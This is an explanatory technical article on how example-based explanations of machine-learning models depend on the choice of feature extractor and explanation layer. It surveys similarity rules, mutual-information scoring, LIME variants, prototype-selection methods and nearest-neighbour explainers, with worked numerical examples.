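# Evaluating example-based explanations built on learned feature extractors

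## What are a feature extractor, an explanation layer and an example-based explanation?

An example-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's behavior by showing data. For example, when a classifier labels a medical scan benign, the doctor might see three earlier scans that the classifier handled similarly. *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), defines these explanations by their format, which is a data point or part of one, such as a crop from a picture. The survey covers only "natural" examples, which come straight from the training data. Generated examples can look unreal, and producing them usually requires a second model that also needs some explanation.

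Someone decided how to describe each scan in numbers and, separately, which rule to use to pick scans from those descriptions. The feature extractor produces the descriptions, and the explanation layer applies the rule to pick the three scans.

### The two parts

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. Here, x is the input, f is the whole trained network, and f(x) is its output, such as a probability for each class. Stopping the computation partway gives a list of numbers that is neither a direct description of the pixels or words nor the final output.

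A feature extractor is any function g that turns x into such a list. The list is the embedding, z = g(x), and the space of all possible embeddings is the latent space. A hidden layer of f can serve as g. If g is the layers of f up to some point, h is the layers after it, and no connection bypasses the chosen layer, then f(x) = h(g(x)). The output of f then depends on x only through z, which is the main reason for using a hidden layer. Two inputs with the same embedding must get the same output, however different they look to a person.

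*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compares three choices of extractor: the raw input, the last hidden layer, and all hidden layers joined into one vector. The raw input carries no information about the model, and the paper includes it only as a naive baseline. Poché and colleagues likewise object that measuring closeness in the input space analyses the data more than the model. They credit Caruana and colleagues with the now common suggestion of measuring it on the last hidden units of the trained network. A separate network can also supply the embedding, but the examples then show how that network arranges the data, and someone has to check whether f arranges it similarly.

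The explanation layer turns the embeddings into the explanation the user sees. It is usually a short search procedure rather than a layer of the network. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) separated the extractor from the explanation procedure to score each one, and compared the extractor to an alphabet and the procedure to a grammar. In the simplest version, which Hanawa and colleagues define formally, a relevance function R(x, x′) scores every training case x′ against the input x, and the procedure returns the highest-scoring case. More elaborate algorithms choose sets of examples at once.

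### What examples can explain

Example-based explanations most often explain a single prediction, but even then "example" can mean different things. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explanations aimed at end users, distinguishes examples by whether they resemble the input and whether the model makes the same prediction for them. A similar example resembles the input, whatever the model predicts for it. If the model predicts the price of a house on sale, a similar example is a nearby house of about the same size and age. A typical example has the same prediction as the input but may not resemble it, while a counterfactual example resembles the input but has a different prediction. Poché and colleagues point out that users expect similar examples to support the model's prediction, so a similar example with a different prediction will only confuse them.

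Examples can also represent a class or the model as a whole. These examples are usually prototypes, each of which represents a group of inputs. For instance, six handwritten fours might together show what a network classifies as a four. However, according to Poché and colleagues, most methods select prototypes without using the model at all, so the prototypes give an overview of the dataset but have no link to f.

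Examples can also be used to explain a single unit of the network instead of a prediction. A unit is one of the numbers in a layer's list, and it has a value for every input. If we run the network over a large collection of inputs and sort them by that value, the inputs at the top are the unit's activating examples. If they all show traffic lights, a reader will guess that the unit responds to traffic lights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 went through the neurons of text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

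Many neurons are less obliging and respond to several unrelated things. The standard account of this is the superposition hypothesis, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise: a network represents far more features than it has neurons, and so it encodes them in overlapping directions of the same space. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes the activations a of some layer, a list of n numbers, and computes a much longer list

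u = σ(W_enc a + b_enc),

where σ is a simple function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. From u it rebuilds the activations as

â = W_dec u + b_dec.

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make ‖a − â‖² + λ‖u‖₁ small. The squared error keeps the rebuilt activations close to the originals. The second term, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of u, pushes most of those entries to zero. Each entry of u is a latent, and each latent is treated as a unit with its own activating examples. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using sparse autoencoders for discovery, gives the intuition that a dataset may span a great many concepts, while any one sentence or image contains few of them.

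A sparse autoencoder is therefore another learned extractor, trained on top of a hidden layer, and it reconstructs that layer's activations imperfectly. He and colleagues put reconstructed activations back into Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, and measured how much of its original performance remained. At two of the three sites they tested within each layer, the model kept most of its performance in the earliest layers, markedly less around layers 2 to 4, and more again in later layers. Activating examples for a latent therefore explain the network only to the extent that the latent is part of the network's own computation rather than a product of the autoencoder's training.

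### The same data, a different example

Three formulas do most of the ranking. For embeddings z and z′:

- Euclidean distance: d(z, z′) = √Σ(zᵢ − z′ᵢ)², where smaller means closer. Hanawa and colleagues use the squared distance with a minus sign, so that a higher score always means more relevant.
- Dot product: z·z′ = Σ zᵢz′ᵢ.
- Cosine: cos(z, z′) = z·z′ / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖), where ‖z‖ is the length of z.

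Suppose an extractor outputs two numbers for each input. The test input has the embedding (1, 0), and there are three training cases to choose from.

| Training case | Embedding | Euclidean distance | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | **0.14** | 0.9 | 0.994 |
| B | (3, 0.5) | 2.06 | **3.0** | 0.986 |
| C | (2, 0) | 1.00 | 2.0 | **1.000** |

The user sees A under the distance rule, B under the dot product and C under cosine. Nothing about the model or the data has changed. Cosine ignores length and compares direction only, and C points exactly the same way as the test input. The dot product rewards length, which is how B wins although it lies furthest away and its direction is the worst of the three. The link between the rules is the identity

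d² = ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2 z·z′.

For a fixed test input, ranking candidates by distance gives the same order as ranking them by their dot product with the input minus half their squared length. For B, the dot product is 3 and half the squared length is 4.6.

Changing either the distance rule or the extractor alone can completely change the explanation. If the distance rule stays the same but a new extractor scales the old embeddings to length 1, the test input stays at (1, 0), C moves to the same point, and A ends up about 0.11 away, so the user sees C. If the embeddings instead come from another network, trained for another task, the test input might be at (0, 1), A at (0, 3), B at (0.2, 1) and C at (2, 1). B is then 0.2 from the test input, while A and C are each 2 away, so the user sees B.

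Once all embeddings are scaled to length 1, the identity reduces to d² = 2 − 2cos(z, z′), so distance and cosine always rank examples in the same order. "Cosine on the hidden layer" and "distance on the scaled hidden layer" then describe the same explanation, but the scaling belongs to the explanation layer in the first description and to the extractor in the second. Anyone attributing a bad example to one of these parts therefore has to specify first where the extractor ends and the explanation layer begins.

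### What makes an explanation good

Whether A is a better explanation than C depends on whether we are judging plausibility or faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Poché and colleagues report that users generally find similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation, which is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing the two is dangerous, and that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning.

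They argue that asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not help, because anyone who understood the model well enough to answer would not need the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies that make different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model. Examples also don't specify what they have in common, so a reader can draw a false conclusion even from a faithful selection. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round, which the model may group by shape while the person looking at them concludes that colour matters.

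The usual starting point for testing explanations is the three grades of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) propose in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Application-grounded evaluation uses real people on the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but on a simpler task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, or see an input with its explanation and try to predict the model's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal definition, such as how few elements the explanation contains, as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate when human experiments have already validated them, when a method is still immature, or when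 human experiments would be unethical.

Even the top grade of evaluation, which uses the real task, measures how useful an explanation is, and this can differ greatly from how faithful it is to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

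### Why anyone wants automatic scores

Human studies take time, money and often the approval of an ethics board, and many researchers skip them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found only 128 papers that tested explanations on people among 18,254 on explainable AI (0.7%). The true share is probably higher. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "user evaluation", so they would have missed studies described only in a paper's body. In an earlier survey of 300 conference papers, which they cite, the share was higher but still only one in five.

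Single units are hard to evaluate because there are so many of them. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 130,000 human responses. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) count 720 units in that study, a small fraction of the thousands that a typical model encodes. Their own study covered roughly 6,000 sparse-autoencoder latents across six vision models for only about $1,300 in pay, with about 440 people receiving $2.95 each. They collected few responses per latent, so the scores are stable for a whole model but unreliable for any particular latent.

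A reliable evaluation of one unit costs more. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that checking one written description of one neuron against every image in a dataset, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. By selecting images more efficiently and combining the ratings better, they reduced the cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720, or from $600 to $4 per description. He and colleagues trained their autoencoders at three sites in each of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, which gives over 1.3 million units at the smaller of their two dictionary sizes, 16,000 latents. The prices come from vision neurons and may not carry over to language, but at $4 per description, evaluating one description of every unit in this small model would cost more than $5 million.

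## Who saw the division earlier, and was it used for scoring?

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez score the extractor and the explanation layer separately. They acknowledge that earlier researchers recognised how much depends on the extractor, but claim that nobody had used the separation for evaluation. That claim is too strong, at least for example-based explanations, because a South Korean group was running comparisons of this kind around 1999.

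### Networks paired with a search for similar cases

The group at the Korean Advanced Institute of Science and Technology paired a neural network with a case-based reasoning system, which handles a new problem by retrieving similar old ones. The network made the prediction, and the retrieval system found neighbouring cases in the same dataset to explain it. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, call such pairs twin systems. They checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers describing 21 distinct systems.

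The Korean group tied the search to the network by giving each feature in the search a weight derived from the network. They compared four ways of computing the weights. One, sensitivity, sets a feature to zero and averages the size of the resulting change in the network's prediction over the training data. Sensitivity and a measure based on the activity of the network's units seemed to do best, though the order varied between datasets. The search procedure stayed the same throughout, so any difference came from how the weights represented the network.

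According to *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019), an Irish group working independently in the mid-2000s fitted a small linear model around each query and used its coefficients as the weights. Kenny and Keane then extended the comparisons to convolutional networks, which process images, in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019). They tested whether the retrieved cases matched the network's predictions, and their own weighting method, COLE, did best. COLE multiplies each hidden activation by its connection weight to the predicted class. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) explains that it does this because the neighbours then tend to share both the predicted class and the features that mattered for it.

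### From LIME to interchangeable parts

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez cite a different line of work, which starts with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near that input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) separated the features the classifier uses from the "interpretable representation" used in the explanation, because a classifier may work with word embeddings that nobody can read. Their representation is a list of ones and zeros marking which words are present in a text, or which superpixels (patches of similar pixels) are visible in an image.

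LIME switches some of these entries off at random, turns each altered list s back into a text or image v, and runs the classifier f on it. It then looks for weights w that make

Σ π(v) (f(v) − w·s)²

small, where π(v) is larger for inputs closer to the original. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short.

Ribeiro and his co-authors saw that the representation and the simple model can fail independently. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no model built on the presence or absence of patches can explain it, because every patch is sepia. The patches may also be adequate while the classifier is so non-linear near the input that no linear model fits it well. They proposed estimating how well the simple model fits the classifier on the sampled inputs and using that estimate to choose between kinds of simple model, but left this to future work.

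Doshi-Velez and Kim generalized the separation a year later. They call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks", and ask what form the chunks take (raw features, derived features or prototypes), how many there are, and how the explanation combines them. They also ask whether people can handle as many prototypes as features, since one prototype may contain far more information. These are hypotheses to test on people, and the paper has no formula for scoring the chunks.

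*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) comes closer to a controlled comparison, because it keeps LIME's interpretable representation and replaces the linear model with an if-then rule. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the rule is that a text containing both "not" and "bad" gets a positive prediction. A rule qualifies as an anchor if the prediction stays the same for at least a set share (95% in the paper's examples) of the altered inputs that satisfy the rule. A linear explanation of the same sentence might give "not" a positive weight, which a reader could wrongly apply to "not good". In the paper's user study, people predicted the model's behaviour more accurately and with less effort from anchors than from linear explanations. The comparison is less controlled for images, because LIME greys out the hidden patches and the anchor method covers them with another picture.

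Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy* (short for "build LIME yourself"), split LIME-style explainers into three modules: the interpretable representation, the sampling of nearby data, and the model that produces the explanation. They call the modules "algorithmically independent", but most of their discussion covers how a choice in one module restricts the others. For tables of numbers, LIME replaces each number with the range it falls in. The classifier needs a number, so LIME has to draw one at random from the range. They identify this random draw as the source of an instability that earlier researchers had noticed but could not locate. Sampling the numbers first and converting them afterwards removes the problem, but the sampler then has to stay close to the original input.

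They also criticise an earlier attempt to improve LIME's sampler, because its experiments switched off the conversion to ranges and so compared two explainers that differed in more than the sampler. Their own demonstration on a two-feature dataset similarly shows that whether a linear model is a good choice depends on the representation it uses. Without an interpretable representation, a linear model gave the features weights of −1.10 and 0.69, which they say have no particular meaning. A decision tree fitted at the same point produced readable rules, since a tree makes its own ranges as it splits the data.

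### Are the two parts orthogonal?

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez cite *bLIMEy* but go further, saying that the extractor and the explanation method play "orthogonal roles". They mean that modifying either part independently can change an explanation's quality. The small example with training cases A, B and C already showed that this much is true.

To attribute a score to one part, however, we need something stronger. Suppose Q(g, e) is the quality of an explanation with extractor g and explanation layer e. Separate credit is straightforward if

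Q(g, e) = a(g) + b(e),

so that replacing one explanation layer with a better one gains the same amount under every extractor. If the gain depends on the extractor, "how good is this explanation layer?" has no single answer. Checking this takes at least two extractors crossed with at least two explanation layers. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez vary the extractor under a fixed explanation method in one experiment and the method for choosing prototypes in another, but never both at once, so they assert the stronger claim without testing it. The problems with LIME on tables are evidence against it.

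### Scoring the extractor by mutual information

Their scores for the extractor start from work in psychology and philosophy on what people value in explanations, mainly simplicity and breadth (how many cases one explanation covers). They add fidelity, which philosophers could take for granted because they were discussing true explanations. All three then reduce to two quantities. With X the input, Z = g(X) the extracted representation and Y the target, they are I(X,Z) and I(Z,Y), where

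I(A,B) = Σ p(a,b) log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

is the mutual information of A and B, the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A low I(X,Z) means that the extractor discards detail and maps many inputs to the same representation, which makes explanations simpler and broader. A high I(Z,Y) means that the representation retains what is needed to recover the target.

For example, take eight equally likely inputs, numbered 0 to 7, and a model that outputs whether the number is at least 4.

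| What the extractor keeps | I(X,Z) in bits | I(Z,Y) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The number itself | 3 | 1 |
| Which of four neighbouring pairs it is in | 2 | 1 |
| Which half it is in | 1 | 1 |
| Whether it is odd or even | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only the half is the best choice here because it discards two bits without losing any information about the output. Real cases are rarely this clear-cut, and simplifying past some point reduces fidelity. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which says that processing X cannot create information about Y, so I(Z,Y) can never exceed I(X,Y) or I(X,Z).

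The same pair of quantities appears in the information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000 and which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez do not cite. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi and Fischer (2016) trained networks to maximise I(Z,Y) under a limit on I(X,Z), and pointed out that without the limit, copying the input would always maximise I(Z,Y). *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treated the bottleneck as a way of explaining a network. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes a related method, VIBI, which even uses the vocabulary of cognitive chunks and trades off their sufficiency against their brevity.

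Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also write that they know of no earlier work on automatically evaluating the interpretability of extractors. But *Network Dissection* (2017) had done this for the hidden layers of image classifiers. People outline colours, textures, objects and other concepts in a set of images once. The method then automatically checks how well the regions that activate each unit overlap the outlines, and scores a layer by the number of distinct concepts that match at least one unit.

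The claim to have been first holds only in a narrow sense. Researchers had been comparing ways of retrieving explanatory examples since about 1999, and had scored representations automatically by 2017. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez added a single framework with separate formulas for the extractor and for each of several kinds of explanation, including sets of examples.

### The copyists of the Avila Bible

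They tried the extractor scores on a dataset describing the page layout of the Avila Bible, which 12 copyists wrote in the twelfth century. Each entry has ten measurements, such as margins and the distance between columns, and the task is to identify the copyist. Their model was a decision tree at most five levels deep. It was right only 60.38% of the time on test data, but anyone can read the true rules of such a small tree and compare an explanation with them.

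The experiment used LIME with three extractors to explain one test case that the tree had wrongly assigned to copyist 7. The identity extractor left the ten measurements unchanged. The random extractor replaced three randomly chosen measurements with −10, a value far outside the normal range. The entropy discretiser replaced each measurement with a range that it learned from small decision trees. The target Y was the tree's own prediction, so I(Z,Y) measured information about that prediction, not the true copyist's identity. R² measures how well LIME's linear model reproduced the tree's probability for copyist 7, with 1 a perfect fit. The figures are averages over 50 runs.

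| Extractor | I(X,Z) | I(Z,Y) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 8.80 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Random | 3.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Entropy discretiser | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The tree has two rules for copyist 7, which together use six of the ten measurements. With the identity extractor, LIME ranked those six highest and correctly marked which ones counted for and against copyist 7. The same six also ranked highest with the entropy discretiser. With the random extractor, one of them, the upper margin, fell to ninth. That extractor had also overwritten the distance between columns, which both rules require to be above −0.10, and LIME then often incorrectly marked what counted for and against the prediction.

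The ranking alone is weaker evidence than it looks. The case satisfies only the second of the two rules, which uses four measurements, and the random extractor ranks all four in its top five. The first rule may still be relevant because LIME describes a neighbourhood, not just a point, but the random extractor fails most clearly in the signs of the evidence.

R² was nevertheless three times higher for the random extractor. It compares the linear model with the tree on data that has already gone through the extractor, so the fit can be good even if the extractor has moved the case somewhere else. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez conclude that nobody should rely completely on such scores. But their own fidelity score, I(Z,Y), has the same problem, since it also ranked the random extractor first and the entropy discretiser last. They warn that the scores may not track the degree of inaccuracy,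 and that this case may be an exception to the random extractor's average behaviour.

Two of the I(Z,Y) estimates are also in an impossible order. The identity extractor keeps everything, so by the data-processing inequality no extractor can have a higher true I(Z,Y). Randomly overwriting three measurements cannot add information about the tree's prediction, yet the estimate rose from 0.49 to 0.51. The gap is small, and the paper gives no spread across the 50 runs, but the error was large enough to rank the wrong extractor first, even with only ten features.

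### What happens with learned embeddings

A hidden layer may have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and mutual information gets harder to estimate as the dimension grows. According to the 2018 survey, the standard algorithm for the information bottleneck becomes intractable for high-dimensional data. But hidden layers would still pose a problem even if we could compute mutual information exactly.

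If Z is a hidden layer that no connection bypasses and Y is the network's prediction, Z determines Y, so the fidelity score I(Z,Y) equals the full entropy of Y whichever layer we choose. That is the maximum score, so a measured difference between layers can only be estimation error. I(X,Z) doesn't separate extractors either. When an embedding varies continuously and depends only on the input, its true mutual information with the input is infinite. If we instead treat a dataset of N distinct images as the only possible inputs, every extractor that keeps them all distinct scores log N, which is about 10.8 nats for 50,000 images.

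Researchers usually avoid this problem by adding noise. *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (2021) describes a method that mixes noise into a hidden layer to limit how much information passes through. I(X,Z) is still intractable, so the method approximates it by assuming the features are normally distributed, and it replaces I(Z,Y) with a bound based on the classifier's loss. This works for finding which parts of a chest X-ray matter, but if the result were used to score an extractor, the score would depend on the noise and the assumed distribution as well as on the layer.

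A further problem for example-based explanations is that a reversible transformation of the embedding can change the nearest neighbours but never changes the mutual information. In the earlier example with the test input at (1, 0), the Euclidean rule chose A at (0.9, 0.1) over C at (2, 0). If we multiply each point's second coordinate by 20, A moves to (0.9, 2), about 2 away from the test input, and C stays 1 away. The user now sees C, although both mutual-information scores are unchanged.

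The *Network Dissection* score does respond to some changes of this kind. *Network Dissection* rotated a layer's channels, which mixes the units without losing information, and found that fewer concepts then lined up with single units. This matters if the examples are meant to explain units, although a rotation leaves Euclidean neighbours unchanged. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes weaknesses in the score. Even in the network that scored best, only a small fraction of units overlapped any concept by more than 4%, and an overlap does not show that the network uses the unit for that concept.

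Mutual information is more useful for extractors that discard something the model needs, such as a discretiser or a separate network. For these extractors, a low I(Z,Y) would be a warning if the estimate is reliable.

### Later uses of the division

Later work has mostly used the division to build and sort explainers. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) adopts the three modules of *bLIMEy* and improves the sampling, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) classifies variants of LIME by the stage each one changes.

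For prototypes, the clearest case is *IDEAL*, a March 2025 preprint by Angelov, Kangin and Zhang. It describes a classifier with two stages, which they call "inherently connected". A pretrained network first turns every image into an embedding. The second stage picks prototypes from the training data and gives a new image the class of its nearest prototype by Euclidean distance. The prototypes determine the predicted class, so they are part of the model, unlike examples retrieved afterwards to explain a separate classifier.

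Angelov and his co-authors vary both stages, so their results are a partial test of orthogonality. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a vision transformer as the extractor. K-means, a clustering algorithm, places each prototype at the centre of a group of similar embeddings.

| Training of the extractor | Random prototypes | K-means prototypes | Gain |
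|---|---|---|---|
| General pretraining only | 72.39% | 79.12% | 6.73 points |
| Also fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 89.90% | 90.48% | 0.58 points |
| Also fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a different task | 63.86% | 73.49% | 9.63 points |

Careful selection of prototypes raised accuracy by almost ten points under one extractor and by almost nothing under another. Fine-tuning on the target task pulls each class into a tight cluster, so nearly any member works as a prototype. These results are not ratings of explanations, and the additive rule might hold better on another scale, but they make it hard to attribute a fixed contribution to a selection method.

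Showing real images also lowers accuracy. A k-means centre is an average and usually doesn't match any actual photograph. On the simpler CIFAR-10, replacing each centre with the nearest real image reduced accuracy from 95.59% to 94.04%, and a vote among the seven nearest prototypes raised it to about 95.3%.

The most accurate extractor is not always the best one. In another experiment, Angelov and his co-authors used bird photographs and painted a coloured square into every training image of three of the five species. An extractor fine-tuned on these photographs came to depend on the squares, which were absent from the test images. With k-means prototypes, the version without fine-tuning beat it by 14.1 points. Accuracy on the marked training data would have been a poor guide to accuracy on the test images.

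Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, make the division part of a definition. Their formalism applies to any prototype network once someone specifies the extractor, the prototypes and the similarity rule. An explanation is then a set of conditions on the embedding, and every input that meets them is guaranteed to get the same class.

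The motivating example is a made-up network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. One image matches the prototypes with strengths 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, where the 8 is for a royal penguin's beak. The network's weights turn these into scores of 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, and the usual explanation shows the user only the strongest match, the beak. A second image has strengths 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, which give scores of 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. The beak is again the strongest match, at 8, so the user gets the same explanation even though emperor now scores higher. The extractor, prototypes and similarity rule are the same in both cases, and the fault lies in showing only one match.

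Even here, the parts are not fully interchangeable. One of their methods for computing an explanation uses an embedding's distance to one prototype to bound its distances to the others. This relies on the triangle inequality, which Euclidean distance satisfies but one minus the cosine does not, so switching to that cosine measure would also require changing the computation.

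## How are examples chosen from a learned representation?

Some methods, such as *IDEAL*, base the prediction on the examples, while others choose examples after making the prediction. Both may show the user the same images, but examples chosen afterwards may not have influenced the prediction.

### Nearest neighbours on a trained network

The simplest method embeds every training case at one hidden layer of a trained network, embeds the new input the same way, and returns the k closest cases as the explanation. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) call their version EBE-DNN in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*. They trained and then froze ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and used one of its 20 convolutional layers as the extractor. EBE-DNN finds the nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and also uses them to predict, outputting their most common label.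 Each neighbour has a weight of 1/k, so if eight of ten neighbours are cars and two are trucks, each counts for a tenth of the vote and the prediction is "car".

The choice of layer mattered far more than k. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the earliest layers returned blue-and-white pictures of all sorts, the middle layers returned cars with a similar front, and the deepest layers returned vehicles that sometimes looked quite different from the original. Dong and colleagues report that on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the neighbours' vote was more accurate than ResNet18 itself at almost every layer. On CIFAR-10, the vote roughly matched the network at layers 16 and 19 but did much worse at layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes. The cat and car examples they discuss in most detail use layer 14, which they don't name as matching the network. They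 have no rule for picking a layer in advance, and the best of 20 layers will tend to look good partly by luck.

In *Interpretable by Design*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) apply the same idea to text and allow classifiers other than nearest neighbours. They fine-tune a language model for a task, average its penultimate-layer outputs over the words of each text, and train a simple classifier, which they call a wrapper box, on the resulting embeddings. They tested four kinds of wrapper box with three language models (BART-large, DeBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large) on two tasks. In ToxiGen, the model judges whether a statement is toxic. In e-SNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The original models were right 81–83% of the time on ToxiGen and 90–92% on e-SNLI. The table gives the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points, across the three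 models.

| Wrapper box | Training cases behind a prediction | ToxiGen | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (k = 5) | The five closest cases | 0.00 to +0.95 | −0.77 to +0.11 |
| Support vector machine | The cases that fix the boundary between classes | −1.38 to −0.21 | −0.04 to +0.44 |
| Decision tree, three levels deep | All cases in the same leaf | −0.22 to +0.32 | −3.99 to −0.08 |
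| L-means (a few clusters) | All cases in the closest cluster | −0.96 to −0.21 | −2.82 to −0.12 |

Most of these changes are small, and none of the Flan-T5 changes was statistically significant. But classifiers with similar accuracy can behave differently. On ToxiGen with DeBERTa, the decision tree lost only 0.22 points of accuracy, yet the share of toxic statements it caught fell by 12.32 points. It also raised fewer false alarms, which offset most of the loss in accuracy. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of inputs.

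Su and colleagues claim only that the examples are faithful to the wrapper box, not to the original network. The claim holds if the wrapper box replaces the network's final layer in practice. If the network still makes the predictions and the neighbours only accompany them, the examples are an explanation added afterwards.

Even when the examples do determine the prediction, there may be too many to show. A support vector machine uses the same boundary cases for every input, so they reveal little about any particular one. L-means reduces the training set to two or three cluster centres, but each centre is an average that no one can read, so a faithful explanation would have to show the whole cluster. In e-SNLI, which has 569,033 sentence pairs, a cluster would average well over 100,000 pairs. Su and colleagues suggest showing only the most central members, and accept that this makes the explanation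 somewhat less faithful.

Nearest neighbours have a milder version of the problem. If three of five neighbours are toxic, the majority vote predicts "toxic", but the two closest neighbours might be harmless, and showing only those two would contradict the prediction. One proposal is to choose neighbours whose majority label matches the prediction. That avoids confusing the user, but it can hide how close the vote was.

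### Summaries of a class

Neighbours explain a single input. To show what a whole class looks like, an algorithm has to choose examples that complement each other, because the three most typical members may be nearly identical.

K-medoids is the oldest of the three common approaches. Given embeddings z₁ to zₙ, it looks for a set S of m real cases that minimises

Σᵢ min_{j∈S} d(zᵢ, zⱼ),

the total distance from each case to its closest representative. It resembles k-means, except that each centre has to be an actual member of the data.

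Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, argue that typical examples alone give a misleading picture of complex data. Their method, MMD-critic, selects prototypes and then "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. Jitkrittum (2017), in seminar slides on the paper, sums up the two as the majorities and the minorities of a dataset. The method uses a kernel k(z, z′), a similarity score that in its usual form is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The prototypes minimise the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the data and the chosen set:

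MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σ_{j∈S} k(zᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈S} k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

The first term is the same for every choice of S. The second rewards prototypes that are similar to many cases, and the third penalises prototypes that are similar to each other. To find the criticisms, the method computes for each case

(1/n) Σᵢ k(z, zᵢ) − (1/m) Σ_{j∈S} k(z, zⱼ),

which compares how crowded the data is around z with how crowded the prototypes are. Cases where this difference is largest in absolute value become criticisms, with an extra term to keep them from all being alike.

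ProtoDash, from *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), gives each prototype a weight that is never negative. Let μⱼ be the average similarity of candidate j to the data, and let K be the table of similarities between candidates. The algorithm maximises

w·μ − ½ wᵀKw

with at most m non-zero weights. It starts with no prototypes and adds the candidate with the largest gradient, μ − Kw, which measures how much of the data around that candidate the current prototypes leave uncovered. Then it recomputes all the weights and repeats. A slower version, ProtoGreedy, computes the actual improvement from each candidate instead of the gradient. The candidates can also come from a different dataset than the one they represent, so someone could look for cases in one hospital's records that best summarise another's.

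A small case shows how much the objective matters. Suppose a class has ten members: six in a tight group A, three in a group B, and one outlier C. We want to choose three of them as examples. For simplicity, similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, and distance is the reverse.

| Method | Examples chosen |
|---|---|
| K-medoids | One from A, one from B, and C |
| MMD-critic | Two from A and one from B, with C as the first criticism |
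| ProtoDash | One from A (weight 0.6), one from B (0.3), and C (0.1) |

K-medoids includes the outlier, C, because that reduces the total distance to zero, but its output doesn't show that C is rare. MMD-critic selects examples to match the proportions of the data, so it chooses a second member of A (MMD² of about 0.016) over the outlier (about 0.127). ProtoDash can represent the proportions with weights, so it doesn't need a second example from A. Without those weights, the ProtoDash examples give a user the same explanation as k-medoids.

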